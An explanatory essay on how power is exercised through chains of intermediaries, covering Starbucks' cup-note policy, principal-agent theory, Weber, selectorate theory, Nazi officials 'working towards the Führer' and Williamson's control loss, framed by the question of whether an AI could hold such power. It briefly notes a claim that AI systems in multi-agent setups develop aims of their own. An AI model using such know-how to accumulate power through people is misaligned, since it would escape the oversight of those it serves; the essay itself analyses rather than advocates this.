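# Indirect agency: how power is exercised through other people, and whether an AI could do the same

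## What it means to act through other people

Indirect agency means bringing about an outcome by getting others to act. A general captures a city this way, and a landlord gets a roof mended. The principal is the one who prompts others to act or on whose behalf they act. An intermediary is a person or system that carries out or passes on the principal's wishes. Economists usually call the intermediary an "agent", but that term is now easily confused with "AI agent", which means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a payment account or email.

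### From an earnings call to a paper cup

On 30 October 2024 Brian Niccol, who had become chief executive of Starbucks that September, told investors that baristas would go back to writing customers' names and messages on cups by hand. He wanted to give the cafés a "human touch", as CNN (2024) reported, and he had heard that the company would need close to 200,000 Sharpie pens. Starbucks had put names on cups in 2012, according to Fortune (2024), but the habit had since faded. Niccol described what he wanted fairly loosely, as little notes and perhaps not everybody's name.

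Several senior executives, the district managers and the store managers stand between Niccol and the baristas who write on the cups. A Starbucks job advertisement for a post in Glen Ellyn, Illinois, describes a district manager as "a leader of leaders", who directs a group of stores through their store managers. The store managers direct the baristas. This is a delegation chain, a series of principals and intermediaries in which each link instructs the next. People in the middle have both roles. A store manager is an intermediary for the district manager and, as far as the barista can tell, the principal whose wishes count.

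By early 2025 the loose idea had become a rule that baristas write on every disposable cup, according to The Takeout's *Why Starbucks Baristas Hate Writing Cute Messages On Your Cup*. The rule varied between stores and districts because managers added their own versions, though The Takeout relied on Reddit posts for this, which are weak evidence of how common the variation was. Such variation can be a symptom of control loss, the share of a principal's intention that is lost because each person in the chain distorts, ignores or misunderstands it.

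The chain has so many links because nobody can direct ten thousand store managers. Starbucks' *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, lists 10,047 company-operated US stores in September 2025, with about 214,000 people working in them, or about 21 per store. The number of subordinates one person directs is that person's span of control. Suppose that Niccol and every manager under him had a span of ten (an assumption for the arithmetic, not the company's real figure). Then 10 executives would direct 100 managers, who would direct 1,000 district managers, who would direct 10,000 store managers, almost exactly the number needed. This would put 1,110 managers between Niccol and the store managers. With spans of 22, he could remove one layer and need only about 500, but each boss would have less than half as much time for each subordinate.

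Niccol can also use contracts to change what people do in stores where Starbucks employs no one. Another 6,813 US stores belong to licensees, companies that pay their own operating costs and employ their own staff. Those staff must still follow Starbucks' detailed store procedures and attend its training classes.

### Five ways of getting someone to act

Principals get intermediaries to act by commanding, paying, persuading, threatening or deceiving them. These methods differ in what the intermediaries know and why they comply.

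| Way | What the intermediary knows | Why the intermediary complies |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The instruction, often without the reason for it | Accepts that the principal may decide matters of this kind |
| Payment | The task and the price | Values the pay more than the trouble of the task |
| Persuasion | The task, and the reasons the principal gives for it | Comes to want the outcome too |
| Threat | The task, and the penalty for refusing | Expects refusal to cost more than compliance |
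| Deception | Something false about the task, its purpose or who wants it | Agrees to the task as the principal describes it |

Command is the least obvious of these, since an order by itself gives nobody a reason to obey. The standard account comes from the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, whose 1951 definition is quoted in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). On Simon's account, a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss's decision settle what he does on the job, within limits that Simon called the "area of acceptance". A barista's area of acceptance includes writing on cups but presumably not lending customers money. Once someone has accepted the job, the boss can give instructions within this area without paying or persuading them again each time.

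Real chains mix the methods. Starbucks' *Leadership Experience 2025* (2025) puts baristas' pay and benefits at more than $30 an hour on average. The same announcement describes persuasion on a large scale. In June 2025 the company brought over 14,000 coffeehouse leaders to Las Vegas for three days of workshops and talks about Niccol's turnaround plan, and it counted the handwritten notes among the plan's early successes. These leaders were in the middle of the chain, and they then had to persuade their own baristas or give them orders.

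Some baristas describe the instruction to write on cups as closer to a threat. Franco, a barista in Chicago and a union delegate, told Fox Business that he risked losing his job if he left a cup blank (*Chicago barista says Starbucks workers are being 'abused verbally' under new CEO*). The union's contract talks had stalled when he spoke, so he had a reason to make the policy sound harsh. But Fresh Cup's *200,000 Sharpies Later, People Hate Those Messages On Starbucks Cups* also reported, citing Business Insider, that managers had disciplined staff over the notes. A customer can't tell from the cup whether a barista wrote on it because she likes the idea, because it is part of the job, or because she fears her manager.

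Deception differs from threats because a person under threat at least knows what he is being made to do. Suppose a courier accepts £50 to deliver what he believes are legal papers, but the parcel holds stolen cash. He may have refused such jobs before, and perhaps he would refuse this one, but he can't make that choice without knowing about the cash.

The line between deception and ordinary command is less clear than it looks in the table. Most instructions leave out some of the reasons behind them, and a barista who doesn't know why Niccol wants notes on cups is merely uninformed. She becomes a deceived intermediary if her manager gives her a false reason and she acts on it. Some cases fall in between, because the principal stays silent about the one fact that would have changed the intermediary's mind.

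### Different aims and hidden facts

Whichever method a principal uses, he faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The two parties want different things, and the principal cannot see everything that the intermediary does or knows. The problem arises only when both conditions hold. An intermediary who wants exactly what the principal wants will report honestly, so the principal loses little by not watching. A principal who could see everything could pay only for good work.

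A principal can be uninformed about an intermediary in two ways, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a standard example of each. With hidden action, which economists call "moral hazard", the principal cannot see how hard the intermediary works. With hidden information, or "adverse selection", the intermediary knows something the principal needs to know, as a used-car seller knows whether the car is bad.

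Their example of hidden action is a gold mine. A find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor result $500. The chance of a find is two in three if the worker works hard and one in three if he shirks. The employer sees the result but not the effort. Under a flat wage the worker gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks. The employer expects this, so she pays the lowest wage the example allows, which is zero, and makes $1,000 on average. If she instead promises $100 for a find and nothing otherwise, hard work raises the worker's expected pay by about $33, so he works hard if the effort costs him less than that. When he does, the employer's average profit rises to about $1,433.

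She still doesn't do as well as she would if she could watch him. Hard work brings in $1,500 on average, and the bonus takes about $67 of it. Part of that $67 merely compensates the worker for his effort. The rest is an agency rent: what an intermediary gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot fully observe it. (Rauba and colleagues label hard work as effort 10. If that is a cost in dollars, a $30 bonus would have been enough and the employer is overpaying.)

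Starbucks has both forms of the problem. Niccol can find out whether stores have pens, but he can hardly find out whether a barista wrote a friendly line or a hasty squiggle. He also depends on others to tell him how the policy is going. On one call he said that employees had given positive feedback on the notes, while baristas were telling CNN, in a story carried by the television station KVIA, that the notes slowed them down and felt "forced". One of these critics was a union leader, and Niccol was defending his own policy, so neither account settles what most baristas thought. Still, good news tends to reach the top of an organization more easily than bad news, and a chief executive with ten thousand stores has few ways to check what he is told.

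Starbucks surveys its staff, and more than 160,000 people in its US stores answered one survey in 2025. It has also tried to learn more about people before hiring them. From June 2025, outside applicants for barista jobs had to get past the district manager as well as the store manager, as Sirtori (2025) reported in *Starbucks beefs up hiring process in search for best baristas*. Economists call this screening. It is a common remedy for hidden information, but it takes up the district managers' time.

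Rauba and colleagues argue in a position paper that the same analysis fits AI systems that hand work to one another. A supervising system splits up a task, and each system below it works from material that the supervisor never sees. The comparison is better supported on these hidden facts than on separate aims, because the evidence the paper cites that AI systems develop aims of their own comes largely from simulated settings. Not every use of AI in a workplace raises the issue. According to Sunil (2026), in *Starbucks explores AI tools to help baristas as it pushes for growth*, the tools that Starbucks was testing in October 2026 help baristas take orders, and helping with an order does not by itself make a tool an AI agent.

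### The right to decide and the power to decide

Starbucks' annual report describes its chief executive as the company's "Chief Operating Decision Maker", an accounting term. Niccol could abolish the cup rule tomorrow, but he may not decide what happens on a busy morning in Glen Ellyn. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he is much better informed and their aims don't clash too badly, she does better to approve what he proposes. He then has real authority, even though she keeps the formal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole add that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

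Their model shows how far this can go. A superior and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects, which all seem alike until someone investigates, and some of which are bad enough that nobody would choose blind. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by working harder. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average that one is worth *αB* to her, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice suits her. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. The superior can therefore expect

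*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own effort.

For example, if the superior is informed 20% of the time (*E* = 0.2) and the subordinate 50% of the time (*e* = 0.5), she chooses the project in 20% of cases, he chooses it in 40%, and no project goes ahead in the remaining 40%. The subordinate therefore chooses two thirds of the projects that go ahead, even though he has no formal authority.

She could take back control by investigating more, but that would take time and weaken the subordinate's motivation. He benefits fully from his effort only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she overrules him. In the model, his reward for becoming better informed is proportional to 1 − *E*. If she raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward halves, and he puts less work into finding good projects. The paper's central trade-off is that a superior who gives up some control gets more initiative in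 return. She can even benefit from giving him the formal right to decide, since he then knows that she cannot overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority downwards while formal authority stays at the top. One is a wide span of control, which leaves the superior less time to look into each subordinate's work. Urgency has a similar effect, and so does having several superiors who must all agree before intervening.

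Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, doubt that a boss can sign away the right to decide at all. They hold that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top and any authority below it is informal. If they are right, a store manager's freedom lasts only as long as her superiors choose to respect it. Their argument is strongest inside a single firm. A licensee, by contrast, has a contract with Starbucks that a court may enforce. In both papers, the person with the right to decide is often not the person who decides, which is the point that matters most for a delegation chain.

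### Grove's measure

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, proposed in *High Output Management* (1983) that a manager's output is the output of the units that the manager supervises or influences. He called this the "single most important sentence" of the book. The blog post *Managerial Leverage* (2006) reproduces a passage from the book in which a head teacher's output is educated students and a surgeon's is a healed patient. A manager's own activities, such as holding meetings and reading reports, count only through their effect on what other people produce. Grove called the size of that effect managerial leverage. A few sentences on an earnings call have high leverage if they change what 200,000 people do with a cup, whether the change is good or bad.

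The word "influences" extends the measure beyond the units a manager commands. Grove also counted the output of neighbouring units that the manager sways, and on that reading Niccol's output includes coffee from stores that Starbucks doesn't run. The measure is also generous, because it credits a manager with everything the unit produces, including whatever it would have produced under somebody else.

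Grove wanted to help managers get more out of their teams. Someone studying the same chains from outside will have other questions. How does one person's wish come to direct the work of thousands, and how much of that wish do they carry out? Could an AI, which has no hands, hold this kind of power? And who is responsible when people carry out the wishes of someone who takes no direct part in the work?

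## Why people carry out a leader's wishes

A barista who leaves a cup blank may lose her job, but a store manager will dismiss her, not Brian Niccol himself, and the manager has a job to lose as well. Rulers face the same limit on a larger scale. A king who wants to punish a rebel needs soldiers, and he can't personally force the soldiers to obey. Political writers have argued from this for more than four centuries that great power always works through other people.

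### One ruler with two hands

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, probably written around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked how a million people come to serve one man who is no stronger than they are. He pointed out that the tyrant has "only two eyes, only two hands" (Harry Kurz's 1942 translation), so the eyes that spy on his subjects and the hands that beat them must belong to the subjects. La Boétie concluded that a tyrant will fall if people stop supporting him, without anyone having to attack him.

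Later in the essay, La Boétie argued that five or six men keep a tyrant in power, and that they have his ear and share his plunder. He thought palace guards were mostly for show, and that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own guards than saved by them. Six hundred people profit under the six men, and the six hundred give six thousand others provinces to govern and public money to manage. Below them are hundreds of thousands more with a small stake in the arrangement. The numbers are rhetorical, but this is recognisably a delegation chain. Its members have a reason to keep the tyrant in power, because without protection from above they would have to answer to the law for what they have done.

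The philosopher David Hume doubted that profit could be the foundation of obedience. His essay *Of the First Principles of Government* starts from the same puzzle, that the few govern the many so easily. He argued that because the governed always have more force than their governors, governors have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". The opinions Hume meant were that the government is useful to the public, that these rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property.

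Hume treated self-interest, fear and affection as secondary reasons for obeying a leader. People don't look to a man for rewards unless he already has some authority or seems likely to get it. Fear also depends on other people's support, since one man's bodily strength reaches only a few feet, and he can frighten people at a distance only if others will act for him. This argument exposes a gap in La Boétie's account. A share of the plunder explains why a chain of supporters holds together once there is plunder to share, but it doesn't explain why the first tax collector obeyed.

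### Obeying because others obey

A soldier may obey a ruler even if he thinks the ruler has no right to rule. Hume allowed for this when he traced a tyrant's power either to our own opinion or to "the presumed opinion of others". In the second case, obedience is a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose.

Suppose, for illustration, that a soldier loses 2 units of whatever he cares about by obeying a hated order. If he refuses, he loses 10 if his comrades stay loyal and punish him, and nothing if enough of them refuse too. If he puts the chance of a general refusal at *q*, his average loss from refusing is 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 only when *q* is above 0.8. So a soldier who is 70% sure that the army is about to mutiny will still obey. If all the soldiers reason this way, they all obey, even though each would be better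 off if they all refused.

The same army, with the same feelings about the ruler, could also mutiny overnight if some event convinced all the soldiers at once that the others were about to. A ruler therefore has good reason to ban meetings and censor newspapers even when his subjects already know what they think of him, because meetings and newspapers let them find out what others think.

La Boétie's advice, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," holds for a nation that acts together, but a villager who followed it alone could be hanged. La Boétie rejected fear as the explanation for obedience, since two or ten men may fear one but a million can't, and blamed habit and a lack of desire for liberty instead. But each of the million may reasonably fear the others, or those of them who carry weapons. Habit still matters, partly because a long record of obedience is the best evidence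 anyone has about what the others will do tomorrow.

### Why an office can outlast its holder

People who obey because others obey need some way of telling whose orders the others will follow. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard classification of these ways in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He was interested in the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command, which is narrower than power, the chance of getting one's way by any means despite resistance. He thought that custom, personal gain and affection were too unreliable to sustain obedience for long, even in combination, and that people who obey normally also believe that the person giving orders has a right to do so.

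Weber found three grounds for believing that a leader's authority is legitimate. Legal authority depends on a belief that certain rules are valid and that people appointed under them may give orders. Traditional authority depends on a belief that long-standing customs are sacred, and that the status of the chief or lord who rules under them is too. Charismatic authority depends on devotion to a particular person, such as a prophet or a war hero, whom followers regard as exceptional.

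Under legal authority, people are, strictly speaking, obeying rules, and the authority belongs to the office those rules create, not to the person who holds it. The rules also set how someone comes to hold the office and limit what they may order. A tax inspector can demand a shopkeeper's accounts because the law gives inspectors that right, but she can't order him to paint her house. When she retires, the right to demand the accounts passes to her successor, even though the shopkeeper has never met him.

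A charismatic leader's staff are disciples whom he has called. They have no salaries, careers or fixed areas of responsibility, and he steps in whenever he thinks one of them is failing. His authority also depends on results. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor. A drought or a defeat counted as a sign that heaven had withdrawn its favour, and the emperor might have to do public penance or even abdicate.

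Offices make long delegation chains practical because each person in the chain can be replaced. When a Starbucks district manager leaves, the company fills the post, and store managers take instructions from the successor even if they have never met. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, describes Weber's model as levels of superiors and subordinates, with written rules, a clear division of labour and professionally appointed officials. It stresses that this was an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model rather than a description of any real civil service. Weber expected real cases to mix his types of authority. A chief executive known for rescuing companies, for example, probably gets some obedience because of that reputation as well as the title.

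### What supporters would lose by switching sides

Even when supporters believe in a ruler's right to command, a rival can offer them a better deal. Selectorate theory explains why they often turn it down. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) sets out the theory, and their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) gives a fuller version. The selectorate (size *S*) is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition (size *W*) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, it was nearly every citizen, though each had only a tiny chance of becoming an essential supporter, and the winning coalition was far smaller.

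A supporter who helps a rival to power can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. The rival needs *W* supporters and has *S* people to choose from. If everyone is equally likely to be picked, the supporter's chance is *W*/*S*, and when that fraction is small, deserting the current leader isn't worth the risk.

The table assumes a selectorate of 1,000,000 people and a leader with $1 billion to share, all of it in private rewards. The formulas are in the University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023).

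| | *W* = 1,000 | *W* = 500,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the whole $1 billion | $1,000,000 | about $2,000 |
| Chance of a place in a rival's coalition | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average value of a rival's best offer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Least the leader must spend in total | about $1 million | about $500 million |
| Left for the leader | about $999 million | about $500 million |

Surprisingly, the third row shows that a rival's offer is worth $1,000 on average, whatever the size of the coalition. A rival who promises to hand out everything offers each member of his future coalition $1 billion ÷ *W*, and each person's chance of being a member is *W* ÷ 1,000,000, so *W* cancels out when the two are multiplied. A member of the small coalition who receives the full $1 million would be giving it up for a gamble worth $1,000, while a member of the large one would be giving up only $2,000 for the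 same gamble. Loyalty therefore rises as *W*/*S* falls, because members have more to lose by defecting.

The leader can exploit this loyalty by paying his supporters less than their full share. He only has to pay "just enough" that they wouldn't do better with a rival, as a speaker puts it in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. In the example, that is slightly more than $1,000 each, so with a coalition of 1,000 he can keep nearly the whole budget.

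Coalition size also changes what the leader spends money on. Suppose clean water for everybody would cost $100 million and be worth $1,000 to each person. A leader with 1,000 supporters could give each of them $100,000 in cash, so he leaves the water dirty. With 500,001 supporters, the same money would give each of them only about $200, so he pleases them more by providing clean water. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the coalition has 100,000 members.

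One example used to support the theory is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and, from 1885 to 1908, also personal owner of the Congo Free State. In Belgium he needed the support of an elected government, and he backed public works, wider suffrage and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo, which had tens of millions of inhabitants, he needed only the Force Publique, an armed force that at its largest had 400 European officers and fewer than 20,000 other men, most of them Africans. There he ran a slave-labour economy in which as many as 10 million people may have died. Comparing the same man in two systems rules out his personality as the explanation, but the systems differed in many ways besides the size of his coalition, including that the Congo was a colony.

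Statistics from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly support this. Among leaders with small coalitions, those with thriving black markets (the marker of bad policy) had a 10% chance of lasting 19 years in office, against 13.5 years for those who delivered peace and strong growth. For leaders with large coalitions, the corresponding figures were 8 years with bad policy and 12.5 with good. Yet the typical small-coalition leader lasted slightly longer with good policy, 5 years against 4. Bad policy helped only those who survived the early years. The researchers call their measures of coalition size "crude and primitive", which seems fair, since they scored each government on a scale with only five values.

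The assumption that a rival picks his coalition at random is harder to accept. A general who brings the rival a tank division surely has a better than 0.1% chance of a good job afterwards. The best defence of the assumption is that the rival can't bind himself to keep his promise, and once in power he may prefer a general who has never betrayed anyone. Hume's objection also applies. The model explains how a leader keeps power much better than how anyone comes to have it, because it begins with a leader who already has $1 billion and therefore has tax collectors who obey him.

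### Officials who didn't wait for orders

In the cases so far, the leader has said what he wants, but in Nazi Germany much of the work went ahead with little instruction. In February 1934, Willikens, a state secretary in Prussia's agriculture ministry, told officials from all over the country that Hitler found it hard to order from above everything he intended to achieve. He said it was therefore everybody's duty to "work towards him", as the London Review of Books article *Hopping in His Matchbox* translates it.

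The historian Ian Kershaw made the phrase "working towards the Führer" famous. His paper of that title (Kershaw 1993) describes Hitler as a strikingly idle administrator. He usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents, and chaired no formal committees after his first years in power. In October 1938 the head of his chancellery had to beg for a meeting about urgent business that had piled up for nearly seven weeks. Stalin, by contrast, sent out a stream of letters and directives and chaired every important committee.

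Nazi policy grew steadily more extreme, and the historian Ian Kershaw argues that most of the pressure for this came from people below Hitler. Hitler stood for national rebirth through racial purity and empire, a goal vague enough to hold quarrelling factions together. It also encouraged party men, civil servants, doctors and lawyers to propose their own projects. Anyone whose project fitted the goal could more or less count on approval, however brutal it was. Invoking Hitler's name was also the way to get promoted.

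Hitler said he asked only that his regional party chiefs in the parts of Poland that Germany annexed be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, were bitter rivals and raced each other to meet this goal. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought Hitler would have to be consulted. Greiser replied that he didn't believe Hitler needed to be asked again.

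Hitler did give orders. He authorised the killing of mentally ill and disabled people in a few lines typed on his private headed paper, and more than 70,000 had been killed by mid-1941. Goebbels instigated the pogrom of November 1938, but Hitler expressly approved it. Kershaw also cites research by Dieter Rebentisch showing that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs more often than historians had once thought, usually when a favoured subordinate prompted him. During the war he dealt with military matters at daily conferences. But the evidence supports the view that his orders could be few, short and vague, and that his subordinates would fill in the rest.

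La Boétie had noticed this behaviour in courtiers, who had to foresee a tyrant's desires and watch his gestures and glances as well as obey him. Kershaw's material suggests a reason for it besides flattery. An official who waited for instructions could expect a rival to act first, so each of them had to go beyond obeying orders and guess what Hitler wanted, because the others were guessing too.

Kershaw draws on Weber to explain why the arrangement was unstable. Germany still had offices and written rules, but a charismatic leader stood above them, and personal loyalty to him counted more than official position. The regime never set up a procedure for choosing his successor, and Kershaw doubts that anyone could have taken over. The Soviet system, which had a party and a doctrine that existed apart from Stalin, outlived him.

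### A trading company with an Indian army

The East India Company, a London trading corporation, ruled much of India until 1858 with the help of Indian soldiers and clerks who had no reason to regard it as the embodiment of their nation. On the eve of the 1857 rebellion, its armies had, by the usual estimates, well over 200,000 Indian soldiers and only about 40,000 Europeans, in a subcontinent of perhaps 200 million people. Indian clerks kept the Company's records, and Indian officials did much of the work of assessing and collecting the land tax.

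The East India Company paid its soldiers from taxes, and the soldiers protected the collection of those taxes. Each man could expect his wages as long as he expected the others to keep doing their jobs, and he could usually count on that for about a century after the Company's victory at Plassey in 1757. An Indian soldier needed to believe that his pay would arrive and that the regiment next door would stay loyal, but not that a board of directors in London had any right to govern Bengal. In 1857 much of the Bengal army, which also had other grievances, stopped believing that the other regiments would stay loyal, and the revolt spread quickly from one garrison to the next. Soldiers the British had recruited elsewhere in India helped to put it down.

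### Founders and chief executives

Weber counted an employer's control of the workplace as authority, even though employees can resign and most soldiers can't. Workers are formally free to refuse the contract, but once they sign it they follow instructions much as soldiers do. He did not count bargaining strength as authority. A big bank has influence over smaller ones if it can dictate terms because they have nobody else to deal with, but it has authority only if it can give them orders and expect them to obey whatever the orders are.

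Business leaders, unlike rulers, can rely on the state for enforcement. A ruler must keep his own soldiers loyal, while a factory owner can call the police to remove a trespasser. The owner depends on obedience that the state has already organised, and on what Hume called the opinion of right to property. If the courts stopped recognising his title to the factory, his staff would soon have little reason to follow his instructions.

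Ownership also determines who can remove whom. A founder who holds most of the voting shares can usually choose the board of directors, so the board can't easily dismiss her. A hired chief executive needs the support of a majority of the board, perhaps six people out of ten. In selectorate theory, that looks like a very small winning coalition, and the theory would predict generous private rewards for those six. The comparison is useful but limited, because directors owe legal duties to the company, and a chief executive who simply gave them its money would be breaking the law.

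Financiers have a different kind of power over a founder and her staff. A founder who runs out of money can't pay her staff, and many of them will leave however much they admire her. Investors and lenders can therefore set conditions that no employee could, such as a seat on the board or a limit on further borrowing. Expectations matter here much as they did in the Company's army. An investor may back a young firm partly because he expects others to back it next year, and engineers join because they expect the salaries to continue. If investors and engineers lose those expectations at the same time, a founder can within weeks lose the power to direct anyone, even though she still owns her shares.

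### People who acted alone

Weber wrote that commanding a large number of people "normally (not always)" requires a staff, and he pointed out that the head of a household rules without one. But the head of a household doesn't hold great power. Inventors, assassins and authors are better tests of whether great power requires a staff, because some of them changed a great deal without commanding anyone.

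Most inventors and discoverers depend on other people to take up their work. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes, and he named the substance responsible penicillin. It became a practical medicine only after Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford purified and tested it more than ten years later, and after American companies learned to make it in bulk. Fleming's discovery led to this work, but he didn't order it and had little control over whether or when it happened.

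In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disrupted thousands of computers within about a day. Nobody had to agree with him or obey him. Other people had built the network the program used, but they were not acting on his wishes. He lost control of the result, since the program spread much faster than he had meant it to.

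An assassin can also kill a leader without anyone's help. In 1939 Georg Elser, a carpenter and the lone attacker Kershaw mentions, hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall, and Hitler left minutes before it went off. Had Elser succeeded, generals, ministers and party chiefs would still have decided what Germany did next. Researchers have measured how much difference such deaths make, but the assassin doesn't control that difference. The officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 knew this, so they planned a coup as well as a bombing, although they realised that they had little popular support for it.

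These cases suggest a narrower claim than the one La Boétie and Hume are usually taken to support. One person can destroy or start something without intermediaries, but to keep a large outcome on the course he intends, he needs people who keep acting on his wishes and change what they do when he changes his mind.

La Boétie's own essay is an example of what happens otherwise. He was a loyal Catholic official who spent his last years arranging compromises between Catholics and Protestants, and he died in 1563 with the essay unpublished. After the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572, Protestant rebels began using it, and it appeared in print five times between 1574 and 1578. His friend Montaigne, who owned the manuscript, had planned to publish it but decided not to, because people he thought wanted to overturn the government were already using it.

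## What is lost between an instruction and its execution

A leader with obedient followers may still not get what he wants. They have to understand his instructions, which most of them will have received through a chain of other people, and carry them out in conditions he didn't foresee.

In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or an argument down a line, each relying only on the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions were sometimes reversed, though the participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one example, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, each from the previous copy, and the last one drew a recognisable cat.

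The economist Oliver Williamson thought that orders and reports in large firms degrade in the same way. He called the result control loss and modelled it in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes him at length and is the easiest place to follow his reasoning. It also cites psychologists who concluded in 2014 that virtually every experiment of Bartlett's type supports Bartlett's findings, with errors more likely the longer the chain of people. A firm isn't quite like these experiments, though, because Bartlett's participants couldn't ask to see the original, whereas a store manager can read the memo from head office or phone somebody.

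### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose every boss in a chain directs *s* people, and there are *n* links between the top and the bottom. The *s* people directly below the top direct *s*² people between them, and so on, so the bottom layer has *s*ⁿ people. If each boss directs seven people, the bottom layer has 117,649 people with six links, and with twelve it would have more people than are alive.

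Suppose each person carries out a fraction *a* of what the person above meant. Williamson assumed that these losses multiply, so that *a*ⁿ of the original intention survives *n* links. For example, if a manager correctly receives 90% of her boss's instructions, and her worker correctly receives 95% of what she passes on, the worker ends up with 85.5% of the boss's instructions. This assumes that nobody lower down corrects a mistake made higher up.

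| | Spans of 7, six links | Spans of 20, four links |
|---|---|---|
| People at the bottom | 117,649 | 160,000 |
| Managers between them and the top | 19,607 | 8,420 |
| Intention that survives if *a* = 0.9 | 53% | 66% |
| Intention that survives if *a* = 0.8 | 26% | 41% |

Wider spans need fewer links and fewer managers, but they also leave a boss less time for each subordinate, which probably lowers *a*. If *a* is 0.9 with narrow spans and falls below about 0.85 with wide ones, the chain with four links loses more than the chain with six.

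A principal can still get a great deal done when half of what he meant is lost along the way. The amount of useful work is the number of people at the bottom multiplied by the share of the intention that reaches them, or (*as*)ⁿ. With spans of seven, six links and *a* = 0.9, that is as much as about 62,500 people would do if they all did exactly what the principal wanted. A seventh link would raise it to about 394,000. Each new layer loses more of the intention but multiplies useful work by *as*, here 6.3, so the total keeps growing as long as *as* is more than 1. With spans of seven, another layer would reduce the total only if *a* were below one seventh.

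This calculation treats misdirected work as merely wasted, but such work can also do harm. Soldiers who misunderstand an order may burn the wrong village. If each misdirected day of work did as much harm as a well-directed day did good, the 117,649 people would achieve, on balance, as much as about 7,400 perfectly directed people.

### Why a firm might stop growing

If more layers mean more useful work, it isn't obvious why any firm stops adding them. In Williamson's model the reason is that wages grow faster than useful work does. Workers at the bottom earn *w*₀ each, and each layer of managers earns *β* times as much as the layer below. Each unit of output sells for *P* and costs *r* in materials and other expenses. With *n* links, the firm's profit is

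(*P* − *r*)(*as*)ⁿ − *w*₀*s*ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*s* − *β*).

The first part is the value of the useful work, and the second is very nearly the total wage bill. (Williamson counts layers of people instead of links, so his formula has *n* − 1 in place of *n*.) Dividing everything by *s*ⁿ gives the profit per worker at the bottom:

(*P* − *r*)*a*ⁿ − *w*₀*s* ÷ (*s* − *β*).

The wages per worker stay the same however long the chain is, but the value of what each worker does shrinks with every link.

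Suppose that workers earn $100 a day and would each bring in $200 a day, after the cost of materials, if they did exactly what the top wanted. Each manager directs seven people and earns one and a half times as much as each of them. Wages, including the managers', then come to about $127 per worker. If *a* is 0.9, each worker brings in $131 with four links but only $118 with five. The firm does best with four links and 2,401 workers, and a fifth link would turn a daily profit of about $9,500 into a loss of about $154,000. If *a* is 0.8, the most profitable firm is one boss with seven workers. If nothing were lost, the firm would always gain by growing.

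Williamson concluded that accumulated control loss is fundamentally responsible for the limits on firm size, and that the best size rises with *a*. In the example, lowering *a* from 0.9 to 0.8 shrinks the ideal firm from thousands of people to eight, so the result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. The model also assumes that principals must pay for labour out of what that labour produces, so a ruler who can conscript people may keep adding layers long after a firm would have stopped.

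Williamson himself came to regard the question as open. In *The limits of firms* (Williamson, 2014) he asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do and more, and wrote that nobody had given an adequate answer. If two firms merged, the new head could leave each of them alone except where interfering would help, so the extra layer of management should cost little more than the head's salary. Perhaps the head couldn't stick to that policy, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy pointed out.

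### Work that adds up, and work that must all succeed

A chain that delivers half of what its principal meant is good enough for some tasks and useless for others. If twenty people are due to pick apples and each is 95% likely to turn up, on average nineteen people's worth of apples reach the barn. Now suppose twenty people each make one part of a machine that works only if every part does, and each is 95% likely to get the part right. The chance that the machine works is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a hundred parts, it would be less than 1%.

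Some tasks can largely succeed even when some of the people carrying them out fail. A king whose tax collectors bring in half of what he ordered is still rich, and a Starbucks barista who leaves a cup blank has spoiled only that cup. Other tasks depend on everyone doing their part. One unit that sets off early can ruin a surprise attack for all the others, and a government that can feed a million soldiers may still fail to keep a plan secret among twenty officials. The size of an organisation is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a task it can carry out.

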